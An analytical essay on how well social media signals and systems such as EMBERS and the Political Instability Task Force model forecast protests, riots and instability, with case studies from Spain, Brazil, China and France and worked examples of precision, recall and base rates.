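### Recruitment in Spain

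A surge in posts can help forecast a protest only if it comes before the protest starts. In Spain in May 2011, most of the surge came afterwards. Campaigners angry about the political response to the financial crisis called a march for 15 May, and tens of thousands of people marched in 59 cities. Hundreds then camped in city squares until the local elections a week later.

*The Dynamics of Protest Recruitment through an Online Network* (Gonzalez-Bailon, Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues, 2011) covers 87,569 Twitter users and 581,750 of their messages about the protests, posted from 25 April to 25 May. Only about 10% of the users had posted about the protests before the march, and nearly all the others started in the ten days after it.

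To study how people joined, the researchers measured what share of the accounts each user followed were already active when that user first posted. This share is a rough version of Granovetter's threshold. The values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, with peaks at 0 and 0.5. Most users joined just after a burst of new activity among the accounts they followed, but the earliest participants did not need one.

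A burst of that kind could be a warning sign, but by then the early participants have already started. Finding them beforehand would be difficult because they were scattered throughout the network, so a watchlist of well-connected accounts would have missed many of them. Well-connected users became important later, when they sent the few messages that spread very widely.

Gonzalez-Bailon and colleagues note that they may have overestimated influence, since people tend to follow others like themselves, and similar people may join at the same time for their own reasons. They also collected messages by searching for 70 hashtags connected with a movement that had succeeded. An analyst working in real time would not have had that list, and would have seen other campaigns that began the same way and faded. The researchers say their study does not help predict when such a mobilisation will happen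 again.

### Hashtags and the next day's protests

The Arab uprisings allow a comparison across many countries, on quiet days as well as busy ones. People organising a protest tend to settle on a few hashtags so that others can find the conversation. The Gini coefficient can measure this concentration, from 0 when all hashtags are equally common to 1 when everyone uses the same one. In almost 14 million tweets from 16 countries between November 2010 and December 2011, a rise of one standard deviation in this coefficient was associated with about 25% more protests the next day. The association held after allowing for the number of protests already taking place and for lasting differences between countries, and also when the busiest protest days were left out.

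That is good evidence of a connection, but a country with four protests today and five tomorrow is already in the middle of a wave. The evidence was much less clear for how protests began. In Egypt, the hashtag #jan25 first appeared in these tweets on 19 January 2011, when it made up 0.1% of them. The hashtag was the date of the march, so anyone who spotted it six days ahead had found an announcement. In Bahrain, people converged on a hashtag almost immediately after protests began.

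The measure would also have raised false alarms. Qatar's highest reading of the whole period came on 2 December 2010, the day the country won the right to host the football World Cup.

### Activity cascades in Latin America

Cadena, Korkmaz and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting Social Unrest Using Activity Cascades*, used cascades of tweets as the warning sign. They collected 353 million tweets from Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela between May 2012 and November 2013, and kept those with at least three words or names from a list connected with unrest. One kind of cascade linked a tweet to any tweet that one of the author's followers sent soon afterwards, within four hours in much of their analysis, even if the follower did not repeat or mention the first message. A second kind used mentions and retweets, which are better evidence that one person influenced another.

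They also worked out when cascades based on followers stay small. Let α be the posting rate of the most active user, Δ the average time for which a tweet can draw in followers, and ρ the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how densely it is connected. If all follower links are mutual, cascades are very likely to die out quickly when

α × ρ × Δ < 1

In simulations on ten networks from Mexico, most cascades jumped abruptly from a few participants to many as the posting rate rose. Analysts should interpret this tipping point carefully, because the formula includes the posting rate but not persuasion. A large cascade can form simply because many connected people are talking about protests at the same time. They may be planning a protest or discussing one they have just seen on television.

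Cadena and colleagues used a regression model to estimate the probability of a protest in each country on each day from the number, size, duration and growth of the cascades. The model predicted protests one to two days ahead with over 75% accuracy. Accuracy was 83% for June 2013, when a huge wave of protests swept Brazil. The researchers trained the model for that month only on data up to May, which made the test harder and more realistic than a random split. EMBERS used a similar model as one of its parts.

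Two details make the result less impressive. As with EMBERS, the lead time is measured to the newspaper report, not to the protest. The model also predicted only whether any protest would occur in the entire country that day. If Brazil had protests on 25 of the 30 days in June, predicting one every day would also have been 83% accurate.

Message counts also leave out the cost of taking part, which was half of Kuran's account of when people speak out. In *Pricing a Protest*, Goode, Krishnan and colleagues (2015) tried to include it by estimating a cost of participating in a cascade and combining that with the usual measures of shape and timing. This seems a sensible addition, because reposting under a real name in a police state can look the same in a log as reposting in a democracy.

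### Weibo posts before strikes and protests in China

Early warning is hard in China because the government punishes some people who post about protests and censors much of what they write. *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2017) still found millions of such posts in a set of 13.2 billion from 2009 to 2013, about 95% of everything on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. The paper compared the posts with 545 large protests, strikes and violent clashes that Radio Free Asia had covered between 2009 and 2012. Its simple, cheap detection method could predict most of these events one day ahead.

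That is high recall, but recall does not measure false alarms. Keywords also pick up many irrelevant posts. When the researchers read samples of 1,000 posts of each type, only 31% to 50% covered an event. Some of the useful posts also came too late to be warnings. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese censors’ looser social media grip ‘may help flag threats’* quotes the researchers as saying that many appeared "before or concurrent with the events".

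The posts that did come early were often public calls to protest. In 2013, residents of Chengdu used Weibo to call for a demonstration on Saturday 4 May against a chemical project. The city government saw the call and made that weekend working days, and only a few hundred people came. A similar protest in Kunming on the same day drew more than 10,000. A forecaster who had predicted a mass protest in Chengdu would have had to record a false alarm, even though the warning was probably sound.

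Outside observers see fewer posts than the Chinese state does. Qin and colleagues cite one estimate that censors removed 27% of posts about collective action, and another that 90% of deletions happened within a day. The company that gathered their data saved posts by the most-followed users at least daily but posts by the least-followed users only once a week, so calls to protest from ordinary people are the most likely to be missing.

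#### Whether posts help protests spread

Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, found that Weibo had a sizeable effect on how protests and strikes spread from place to place between 2009 and 2017. Posts could precede protests without affecting them, so they tested for an effect by using Weibo's rapid growth, which strengthened communication between some cities more than others. They measured the links between cities from posts and reposts. Weibo also spread unrest from one cause to another, for example from corruption to the environment.

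*Social Media and Collective Action in China*, an earlier version of the paper by Wu, Strömberg and Qin, adds that the effect was short-lived and mostly linked similar events. This suggests that after a taxi strike in one city, the cities whose residents exchange the most posts with it are at higher risk of a similar strike for a short time. A warning based on this pattern would not have helped anyone foresee the first strike.

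### Searches for "we" and "us"

All these signals come from people who are already talking about protest. Measuring the mood before then might give earlier warning. Psychologists have found that people who identify strongly with a group say "we" more often and are more likely to protest for the group. *‘We Shall Overcome’* tested whether Google searches for such words rise before protests. It covers 164 weeks in the United States, from January 2017 to March 2020, with 23,481 protests and about 12.6 million participants. Weeks with more searches for "we", "us", "our", "ours" and "ourselves" were followed by weeks with more protests and more participants. Searches for "I" and "me" had no reliable effect.

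The paper's headline figures are wrong, however. It reports that a 1% rise in these searches predicts 13.67% more protests and 47.45% more protesters the following week. The model's coefficients, for a rise of one standard deviation (3.38%), were 0.17 for protests and 0.59 for protesters. Calculating the effect in a model of this type requires raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient, but the paper multiplied the coefficient by e instead.

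| | Coefficient | Effect of one standard deviation, as published | Corrected | Effect of a 1% rise, as published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 0.17 | +46% | +19% | +13.7% | +5% |
| Protesters | 0.59 | +160% | +80% | +47.5% | +19% |

The corrected effects are still considerable, but searches explained only about 6% of the variation in the number of protests and 12% in the number of protesters. The link also depended on the method. The effect on the number of protests was significant at the 1% level in 13 of 36 reasonable versions of the main analysis. None of the versions forecast weeks outside the data used to fit the model.

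The searches are also a doubtful measure of group feeling. Google Trends ignores capital letters, so "us" includes searches for news about the US, and interest in national politics could easily rise before a protest. It also includes searches for *Us*, a horror film released in March 2019. Timoneda and Wibbels tracked searches for the word "protest", which is a much clearer signal and relies on a less ambitious theory.

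Emotions in tweets have a different weakness, in that what they predict varies between movements. Valdenegro Ibarra (2022), in *On The Correlates of Group-based Emotions of Social Movements in Social Media*, used language models to label anger, fear, joy and sadness in tweets about the 2019 protests in Chile and Hong Kong and about the climate movement Fridays for Future. Anger was the most common emotion in all three. Several emotions predicted violent or peaceful action, but not consistently across the movements, so a model fitted to the protests in Chile might give misleading predictions for Hong Kong. Reports of earlier protests, by contrast, were strongly linked to later ones.

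### How much notice

The signals that hold up best typically appear a day or two before a protest, because they come from the work of mobilising people. Compton, Lee and colleagues (2014) observe in *Using publicly visible social media to build detailed forecasts of civil unrest* that people use social media to organise and announce strikes and marches. Calls to protest, hashtags and bursts of recruitment can't appear until somebody has begun mobilising. They may come weeks ahead if the organisers plan that far in advance, or hours ahead if a crowd gathers in response to the morning's news.

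A day's warning is enough to bring in several hundred public-order officers, as London's police did in 2024, or to move an embassy's staff indoors, but not to settle the dispute behind the protest. The searches for "we" and "us" give a week's warning, but their link to protest is so weak that few officials would be wise to act on it. For longer notice, an analyst has to make predictions without data on the early spread online. This proved difficult even for retweets, where the data are far better than for protests.

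## Forecasts of protest issued before the event

The studies of spreading suggest that posts give a day or two of notice before a protest. EMBERS, a system that emailed forecasts for ten Latin American countries to its American sponsor, IARPA, had a mean lead time of almost ten days by its third year, and 87% of its warnings counted as correct. An outside team scored these forecasts, but the scoring rules were generous, and much of the extra notice seems to have come from protests that organisers had already announced.

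### From raw data to a warning

Ramakrishnan and colleagues defined civil unrest broadly, as people protesting against a government or other large organisation over a policy or situation. The definition excludes a gang stopping buses to extort money from their owners, but includes a march afterwards against the government's failure to control the gangs. The researchers chose Latin America partly because it had protests every day, newspapers that covered them well and a growing number of people on social networks.

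EMBERS ran five models side by side:

- The planned-protest model looked for announcements in news, blogs, tweets and Facebook event pages, and converted phrases such as "next Saturday" into calendar dates.
- The volume model was a regression that estimated the probability of a protest in a country. Its inputs included daily counts of protest-related words, the exchange rate against the dollar, and the number of people using Tor, a network that hides its users' identity and location. A technique called LASSO dropped the inputs that added little.
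- Dynamic query expansion started with a few words such as "protest" and "march", found the terms most typical of tweets containing them, and searched again with those terms. The list usually settled after three to five rounds. In Venezuela in 2014 it picked up protests over a shortage of toilet paper, which few people would have put on a fixed list of keywords.
- The cascade model used the follower and retweet cascades that Cadena and colleagues studied, and forecast the next day's protests.
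- The baseline model used no platform data at all. It looked for combinations of place, reason, group and weekday that had occurred at least twice in the past three months, and predicted them again two weeks ahead.

A fusion step then merged the results. It discarded exact duplicates and treated two warnings that differed only by a day or two as one warning with a revised date. If a model could not identify a city or a group, the fusion step filled in the most common one from past protests, so some details in warnings drawn from tweets did not come from the tweets. The step could also replace an unlikely city with a more likely one nearby.

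Finally, EMBERS estimated how well each warning would score and held back those with low estimates. Analysts could adjust this filter. *EMBERS at 4 years* reports that some users wanted as many warnings as possible and sorted through them by hand, while others wanted a few reliable ones about a particular country or question.

Each EMBERS warning gave a date, a city, a reason for the protest, the group likely to protest, a probability, and a prediction of whether the protest would be violent. One published example forecast a violent protest by business people in Caracas on 18 February 2014. Its supporting evidence included a news article from 17 February, and the accompanying summary mentioned a march on the Interior Ministry planned for the 18th. EMBERS had found an announcement a day ahead and turned it into a structured forecast, which is useful but can be done without assessing whether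 a society is becoming unstable.

### What counted as a correct warning

EMBERS's basic matching rules required only that the warning and the protest be for the same country, that their dates be within seven days of each other, and that the warning be sent before the newspaper report.

Under the last rule, a warning can count even if it was sent after the protest. If people protest on a Monday and the newspaper reports it on Wednesday, a warning sent on Tuesday has a lead time of one day. The average lead time was nearly ten days, so such cases can't have been the majority, but the published averages don't show how many there were.

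The seven-day rule can also stretch the lead time. Suppose EMBERS warns on 1 June of a march on 2 June, but no march takes place. An unrelated protest happens on 9 June and appears in the newspaper on 10 June. The warning can still count as correct, with a lead time of nine days.

A warning with a randomly chosen date would often have counted as a match too. If a country has two protests a month on random days, an average of one will fall within the 15 days that a warning covers (the date itself and seven days either side). The chance of at least one protest in that window is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. With ten protests a month, the chance rises to 99%. If the warning had to name the exact day, the chance in the country with two protests a month would be about 6%.

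If almost any warning can match almost any protest, precision depends mainly on how many warnings the system sends, because each protest can match only one warning. With 100 protests and 200 warnings, every protest is matched but only half the warnings are, so precision is 50%. If the system sends only 60 warnings, all of them are matched, so precision is 100% and recall is 60%.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' results for one month are much like this. The last column shows the number of warnings sent per protest, which equals recall divided by precision because matches are one to one.

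| Country | Recall | Precision | Warnings per protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1.00 | 0.45 | 2.22 |
| Uruguay | 1.00 | 0.46 | 2.17 |
| Argentina | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| El Salvador | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.45 |
| Mexico | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Ecuador | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| Venezuela | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| Chile | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Paraguay | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Colombia | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

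In the six countries with the most warnings per protest, every protest matched a warning. In Paraguay, every warning matched a protest. Only Venezuela, Chile and Colombia had both unmatched warnings and unmatched protests. A system that picked dates at random and sent the same number of warnings could have had similar precision and recall, though these results don't prove that EMBERS was guessing.

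#### The quality score

The scorers also graded how closely each matched warning fitted its protest, on a scale from 0 to 4:

quality = date + location + event type + population

Each part is worth up to one point. The date score drops by a seventh of a point for every day of error. The location score includes a third of a point each for the right country, state and city. The event-type score includes a third of a point each for forecasting civil unrest at all, giving the right reason, and correctly predicting whether it would be violent. The population score is 1 for the right group and 0 otherwise.

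Suppose EMBERS forecasts a peaceful wage protest by factory workers in Rio de Janeiro on 10 June, and the forecast is matched to a protest of the same kind in São Paulo on 13 June. It scores 0.57 for the date, 0.33 for the location, and a full point for each of the other two parts, for a total of 2.90. The average for the month in the table was a respectable 3.11, but this forecast scores nearly as much and would be of little use to police in São Paulo because it names the wrong city.

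The scorers matched warnings to protests in the way that gave the highest total quality. A stricter version required matches to keep chronological order, so the earlier of two warnings could not be matched to the later of their two protests. This reduced the number of matches and their quality, but EMBERS still did better than a model that repeated recent history.

### Three years of results

IARPA set targets for each year, which *EMBERS at 4 years* reports alongside the results. The targets are in brackets.

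| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lead time, days | 3.89 (1) | 7.54 (3) | 9.76 (7) |
| Recall | 0.80 (0.50) | 0.65 (0.65) | 0.79 (0.80) |
| Precision | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.94 (0.65) | 0.87 (0.80) |
| Mean quality | 2.57 (3.00) | 3.10 (3.25) | 3.40 (3.50) |
| Probability score | 0.72 (0.60) | 0.89 (0.70) | 0.88 (0.85) |

Precision rose sharply in the second year, but EMBERS also sent fewer warnings per protest. Dividing recall by precision gives about 1.36 at month 12, 0.69 at month 24 and 0.91 at month 36. Between the first and third years, recall stayed almost the same while warnings per protest fell by a third, so EMBERS did become more efficient.

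Warning quality improved every year but always missed its target. A warning that had the right day, reason and group but named a city in the wrong state would score 3.33, so warnings could average 3.40 even if many named the wrong city.

The probability score is 1 minus the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. At month 36, giving every warning an 87% chance of matching, which was the overall match rate, would have scored 1 − 0.87 × 0.13, or 0.89. EMBERS scored 0.88. It also scored slightly below the equivalent constant forecast in the two earlier years. This is a demanding comparison because nobody knows the match rate in advance, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that warnings with higher probabilities did match more often. Still, the probabilities would not have helped an analyst much in deciding which warnings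 to ignore.

Lead time was the easiest target to meet. The researchers explain that organisers sometimes plan events several weeks ahead, so finding the announcements was enough. The baseline model probably helped too, since it always issued predictions two weeks ahead. If half of the matched warnings came from that model and half came from elsewhere, two days before the newspaper report, the mean lead time would be eight days. The results don't show the actual mix, so an official can't use the mean to judge how much notice they would get of a new kind of protest.

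### Comparison with recent history

A better test of EMBERS is to compare it with a simple rule, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues did. Their base-rate model issued warnings at the rate at which similar protests had occurred over the previous three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher on quality under the usual matching rules, and about 1.0 points higher under the stricter 300-kilometre rule. In 2013, EMBERS issued almost twice as many warnings that were right in every detail as the base-rate model did.

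This is the best evidence that EMBERS could forecast protests, particularly where they would happen. The results for its separate models are weaker. The baseline model, which forecasts only from past protests, averaged 3.0 on quality. Dynamic query expansion averaged 2.97, the volume model 2.88 and the planned-protest model 2.76. The cascade model also averaged 3.0, but it issued warnings in only two countries during the month studied. Warnings based on platform data were therefore no more accurate on average than those based on history alone, though they may have covered protests that could not be predicted from past ones.

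EMBERS outperformed the base-rate model most in months of upheaval. In months such as June 2013, it scored nearly 0.5 points higher on the protests that were unusually numerous. The two did about equally well in ordinary months such as November 2013.

However, the way the researchers identified those protests favours EMBERS. They sorted protests by country, group and reason, used the previous three months to work out how many to expect in each category, and called a category surprising if the actual number was more than five standard deviations from the expected one. A model that repeats the previous three months will almost inevitably do badly on protests chosen because they differ from those months.

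*EMBERS at 4 years* lists 13 country-months from May 2013 to October 2014 as surprises. Four are the second month of an upheaval already on the list, such as Brazil in July 2013. A fairer baseline would have been a rule that repeats the past week, because that rule would also respond soon after a wave of protest began. Without that comparison, EMBERS's advantage over a three-month average shows that it adapted faster, but not that it predicted upheavals before they started.

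### Brazil in June 2013

Brazil's protests of June 2013 began over a rise in bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais and grew into demonstrations by millions of people against corruption, government spending and police brutality. In 2014 Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote that EMBERS had successfully forecast the rise and fall in protests. The 2016 paper corrects this, stating that EMBERS missed the initial rise but then forecast the tenfold growth that followed, the spread to other cities and the involvement of the general population.

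About 68% of EMBERS's warnings in this period came from its planned-protest model. Once the wave of protests had started, organisers used Facebook, Twitter and the press to announce the next marches, and EMBERS collected the announcements. Many of the protests also took place in cities hosting matches of the Confederations Cup, an international football tournament with a published schedule. On 27 June, about 5,000 protesters clashed with police near the stadium in Fortaleza during a semi-final. EMBERS had sent a warning the day before.

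The tournament's last games took place in Rio de Janeiro and Salvador on 30 June, again with mass protests. EMBERS had sent several warnings of protests in Rio on 28 and 29 June, and one for Salvador on 29 June. The researchers count these as correct predictions, although the dates were one or two days early. An official who had put extra officers on duty only on the forecast dates would not have had them there on the 30th.

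An official would probably have most wanted a warning at the start of June, before anyone knew that a fare rise of 0.20 reais would bring millions into the streets. By the time the later warnings came, people across Brazil already knew that protests were under way. Those warnings were still useful for deploying police and avoiding trouble spots, and tracking a wave of protests accurately by city is hard.

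#### Other successes and misses

EMBERS had mixed results elsewhere. In Venezuela in early 2014, it detected some of the first calls to protest around San Cristóbal and correctly forecast that students would take part and that the protests would turn violent. In Mexico, protests spread after 43 students disappeared in September 2014, and EMBERS forecast the October increase about three days ahead. In Colombia, it detected a truckers' strike from the beginning but predicted too many protests for 11 and 12 February 2015.

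*EMBERS at 4 years* openly reports the system's failures. One came in March 2015, when about a million Brazilians demonstrated against President Dilma Rousseff. EMBERS detected the start of the protests but missed their sudden growth. The team had recently changed the software that recognised dates in text. The replacement did not support Portuguese, so they had translated its Spanish rules, but the translation was inadequate and the planned-protest model stopped recognising many of the dates it needed.

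On 1 December 2014, huge crowds across Mexico demanded President Peña Nieto's resignation. EMBERS had forecast a nationwide protest for that day but not its size or the cities involved. Organisers had chosen the anniversary of his inauguration and spread the date through the hashtag #1Dmx, short for "1 December, Mexico", which the software didn't recognise as a date. Current language models would probably read both the Portuguese and the hashtag correctly, which should make these two misses easier to avoid. Better language processing would not have helped much in the first days of June 2013, because there was less text to analyse.

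### Removing Twitter and Facebook

The researchers also compared the full system with versions that used only some of its sources. With news, blogs and other traditional media but no social media, recall fell by 33%, while lead time rose by 30%, precision by 79% and quality by 8%. With only social media, recall fell by 14%, lead time by 55% and quality by 16%, while precision rose by 35%.

Social media helped EMBERS find more protests, but traditional media gave more notice. According to the researchers, this is because people chat on social media day to day, while signs of organisation and calls to protest often appear in traditional media. For example, a union planning a strike for next month is likely to tell the newspapers.

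Precision rose so much partly because there were fewer warnings. If recall drops to 67% of its earlier value and precision rises to 179% of its earlier value, the number of warnings must have fallen by about 63%. With fewer warnings to match to the same protests, a larger share of them matched. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so a 79% rise also means the full system started below 56% in this test, lower than at any of the yearly milestones.

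This result is discouraging for anyone hoping that posts reveal unrest before journalists notice it. But it comes from one system, whose strongest source of long-range warnings was announcements. A system designed to find hidden discontent might get more from social media.

### Announced and spontaneous protests

*EMBERS at 4 years* sorts protests by whether their cause and timing are known beforehand. Planned protests have a known cause and date, and the researchers consider them the largest and most significant. Recurring protests follow a regular schedule and are usually small. One example is the weekly gathering, in the same square, of mothers whose children disappeared under Argentina's military dictatorship.

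Spontaneous protests grow out of a known grievance, but nobody knows in advance when they will start. A video of police brutality or a sudden change of policy can start one, but the researchers say it is hard to tell which incidents will. They count the Brazilian protests of 2013 as spontaneous. The last category is "black swans", rare events whose cause and date cannot be foreseen, such as the rapid rise of Islamic State. The researchers doubt that anyone can forecast how these begin, and aim only to track them once they have begun.

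The published scores combine announced and spontaneous protests, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose organisers announce 70 of 100 protests and the other 30 are spontaneous. A system that catches every announced protest but only nine of the spontaneous ones has a recall of 79%, the same as EMBERS at month 36, even though it misses 70% of the spontaneous protests. Reporting recall separately for the two groups would show how well the system predicts each. This would take little extra work, because the planned-protest model already recorded which warnings were based on an announcement.

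Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that forecast quality fell as lead time increased, but rose again at longer lead times. They attribute the rise to Facebook event pages and similar sources, which give the details of a protest far in advance. This suggests indirectly that good forecasts more than a week ahead were mostly of protests that some people had already decided to hold.

The researchers also argue that governments can learn more from protests than from opinion polls, because protesters sacrifice something to take part and so show how strongly they feel. A government that used such a system to learn of a grievance early could respond to it, and the protest might shrink or become unnecessary. The researchers accept that any government, democratic or not, could abuse the forecasts, and they propose transparent, accountable institutions as the safeguard rather than a ban on the research.

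They go further and suggest that forecasts could help dictatorships give way peacefully, since a dictator without honest information about public opinion may fail to negotiate in time. That is possible, but a dictator can also use the information to arrest organisers or, as officials did in Chengdu, to keep people off the streets.

### Claims since EMBERS

By 2016 the EMBERS team was forecasting protests in several regions of the world. The team said that compiling the list of actual protests took more labour than any other part of the project, which may help explain why few others have had outsiders score their forecasts. Nobody can count a forecaster's failures without such a list, even if the forecaster describes the method and reports some successes.

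*AI helps SASRIA forecast national risks* (Malinga, 2026) reports a talk by Muzi Dladla, an executive at SASRIA, South Africa's state-owned insurer for losses from civil unrest and other risks that ordinary policies exclude. SASRIA and the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a South African research body, use AI to combine social media with other data, and social scientists help interpret the results. Dladla said this helps SASRIA understand what may be developing "weeks before the event happens", but that it can't necessarily predict exactly when people will destroy property.

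Malinga does not give the number of warnings, the share that were correct or the rate of false alarms. The claim could be true in a weak sense, because organisers announce many South African protests in advance, and Dladla gave a major looming protest as an example of what social media can reveal. Forecasts that are too imprecise for the police can also be useful to an insurer. If SASRIA knew that the risk in one province would be double the usual level for the next two months, it could arrange more reinsurance without knowing the day. To show that it can estimate risk this way, it would need to publish dated estimates for every province, including those with low risk, and later compare them with claims for riot damage.

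Nepal's uprising of September 2025 would be a good test for any system that was recording forecasts at the time. The government blocked Facebook, X, YouTube and many other services on 4 September. Young people marched in Kathmandu on 8 September, and 19 people died that day as police fired on crowds. The prime minister resigned on the 9th. The march had been organised online, so a forecaster could have scored well under EMBERS's rules by repeating its date and place. Forecasting that the government would fall within two days would have been much harder. Anyone who claims to have done so should have a forecast issued before 8 September that predicted more than a march, and it isn't clear that anyone does.

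### France, 17 October 2026

In France, the date of a protest was public for more than a month beforehand, but the authorities still badly misjudged the event. *From TikTok to the Streets?* (Dekens, 2026) traces the date to a viral TikTok video by a user with no known connection to the Yellow Vests, the protest movement that began in 2018. New or renamed accounts repeated the date, along with AI-generated posters that made it look as if a national movement already existed.

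Phillips and colleagues raised this difficulty with treating social media users as sensors. Unlike thermometers, users influence one another, so a false report can spread as if many people had confirmed it separately. With a call to protest, the false report may even become true, because if enough people believe that everyone is going out on 17 October, they have a reason to join.

Dekens, an analyst of openly available information, dated his assessment 7 October. He judged the day a "potential convergence point" for several groups rather than a coherent movement. Rating the stages of mobilisation separately, he found the online story mature, physical preparation uneven, and links between the groups only beginning to form. He wrote that further growth in online reach would matter less than signs that separate groups were sharing locations, logistics or a common trigger.

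That was sensible advice, and groups with different grievances did protest together. Xinhua's *Around 550,000 people take part in protests across France, about 400 arrested* (2026) lists farmers, climate activists, trade unions and students among the demonstrators. But Dekens's ratings are not probabilities, and "potential convergence point" would have described a quiet day almost as well, so nobody can score the ratings as MITRE scored the EMBERS warnings.

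Official forecasts were more specific. The day before the protests, the radio station RTL reported in *Mobilisation du 17 octobre* (2026) that police intelligence expected 60,000 to 110,000 demonstrators outside Paris, according to a note it had seen. Internazionale's *Anatomia di un fiasco* (2026), citing the newspaper Libération, reports that Interior Minister Laurent Nuñez predicted 150,000 in total. EconoTimes' *France Counts 550,000 Marchers as School and Cost Grievances Converge* (2026) reports that he later told lawmakers the authorities had expected 220,000. The sources don't explain the difference.

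All three figures were far too low. *Half a million protesters sweep France in major show of youth unrest* (Ataman, Nicholls and Haq, 2026) reports that the ministry counted 550,000 people, including 110,000 in Paris. The 440,000 outside Paris were four times the top of the range in the police note. Organisers put the national total at 800,000. People looted shops in several cities and entered or tried to enter town halls in Marseille, Lille, Calais and Angers.

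The authorities had foreseen some of the danger. Police wrote in their note that mobilisation was snowballing and warned of "eruptive" and poorly prepared actions, and Nuñez said publicly that he feared damage by the far left, according to LCP's *Manifestation du 17 octobre* (2026). The authorities' main failure was not foreseeing how large the protests would be and how many problems would arise at once. Nuñez told a parliamentary inquiry on 3 November that the day was a failure and that what they had failed to anticipate went beyond numbers, according to LCP's *17 octobre* (2026). He had offered to resign, but President Macron had refused.

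Under the EMBERS rules, a warning could score highly despite being wrong about a protest's violence and size. A warning sent in mid-September might have predicted a peaceful protest over energy prices by the general population in Paris on 17 October. If the newspaper record gave the same reason and group, the warning would earn full marks for date, location and population, and two-thirds of a point for event type, because it was wrong only about violence. It would score 3.67 out of 4, with a lead time of about a month. EMBERS's warnings had no field for crowd size, so expecting 50,000 people instead of 550,000 would not have lowered the score.

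Forecasters could fix this by stating a range for turnout and a separate probability of serious violence. Turnout and violence are both hard to predict from posts. Online reach is a poor guide to how many people will march, as Dekens stressed, and violence may depend on decisions the police make on the morning of the protest. The French forecast got both wrong, despite weeks of public calls and three weeks of student protests beforehand.

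The official tone changed quickly after the violence of 17 October. For the next national protest, on 24 October, the government deployed 70,000 police. Yaktu's *Le 24 octobre, la mobilisation nationale se poursuit* (2026) reports that the ministry counted 410,000 demonstrators and that the day was mostly calm, with clashes towards the end and nearly 1,000 arrests. Before the third protest, on 31 October, people around the minister said they expected urban violence comparable to that of 17 October, according to La Télé's *Manifestation en France* (2026). Forecasters who have just missed a riot have a strong incentive to predict another, and a calm day with 70,000 officers on the streets can't show whether such a prediction was wrong, because the police may have prevented the violence.

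## Rare events, false alarms and when a warning is worth acting on

Officials who receive a warning need to know how likely the event now is, which is the warning's precision. They can work it out from the recall, the false positive rate and the base rate:

precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all periods with a correct warning, and the denominator is that share plus the share of periods with a false warning.

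If a city has a riot in 1% of weeks, 10,000 weeks contain 100 riots. A system with a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, close to the rates for 20-minute warnings in r/place, would catch 50 of them and raise about 366 false alarms in the 9,900 quiet weeks. Its precision would be 50/416, or 12%. The table gives the same calculation for other events. Its last row uses the Council on Foreign Relations' count of six to seven coup attempts a year, spread over about 190 countries.

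| Event | Share of weeks | False alarms per correct warning | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riot every ten weeks | 10% | 0.7 | 60% |
| Riot every two years | 1% | 7 | 12% |
| Riot every 19 years | 0.1% | 74 | 1.3% |
| Coup attempt in an average country | 0.07% | 112 | 0.9% |

Borrowing the game's error rates is only an illustration, and a system for riots or coups would probably do worse.

The same formula is easier to use with odds. Before the warning, the odds of a riot in the second row are 1 to 99. A warning multiplies them by recall divided by the false positive rate, which is 13.5, giving odds of 13.5 to 99, or a probability of 12% again. For a warning to be right half the time, that ratio would have to be 99, so a system with 50% recall would have to limit false alarms to 0.5% of quiet weeks. Reducing false alarms improves precision more than catching more riots does. Raising recall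 from 50% to 100% would lift precision from 12% to 21%, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would lift it to 58%.

Predicting over a longer period also raises precision. A city with riots in 1% of weeks has about a 41% chance of at least one in a year, if the weeks are independent. The warning is then less useful for deciding when to act, but diplomats often want a year or two of notice for civil wars and the collapse of governments.

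### Severe instability, two years ahead

The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA, built the best-known forecast of this kind. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010), its researchers counted three kinds of event as instability:

- civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths in total and 100 a year
- "adverse regime changes", mostly sharp moves from democracy towards dictatorship, but also revolutions and the collapse of central government
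- genocides and mass killings of political opponents

They found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, or one in about 1.9% of country-years (one country observed for one year).

The researchers compared 117 of these episodes with 351 stable country-years from the same regions and years, using data from two years before. They tested many economic, social and political measures and kept four: the type of regime, infant mortality, state discrimination against a minority, and whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts. Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability were highest in partial democracies where rival blocs treated politics as winner-take-all, at more than 30 times the odds in full autocracies.

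This model correctly classified about 80% of the unstable cases and 80% of the stable ones. Among the tenth of cases it rated most dangerous, 87% went on to have an episode. But countries about to become unstable made up a quarter of this sample, so an official using the model would not have seen 87% precision.

Goldstone and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, ranking every eligible country for each year from 1995 to 2004 with a model estimated only from earlier years. They counted the top fifth as warnings.

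| | Instability two years later | Remained stable | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| Other countries | 3 | 992 | 995 |

Recall was 86%, the false positive rate was 19% and precision was only 7%. The top tenth contained 14 of the 21 episodes, a precision of about 11%, compared with 87% in the matched sample. Most of this difference comes from the base rate of instability, which was 25% in the matched sample and 1.7% here. With the matched sample's recall and false positive rate, precision at the 1.7% base rate would have been about 26%.

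The model was much better at identifying safe countries than those heading for an episode. Only three of the 995 lower-ranked country-years (0.3%) preceded an episode, so a ministry could have closely monitored only the higher-ranked fifth of countries and missed few episodes.

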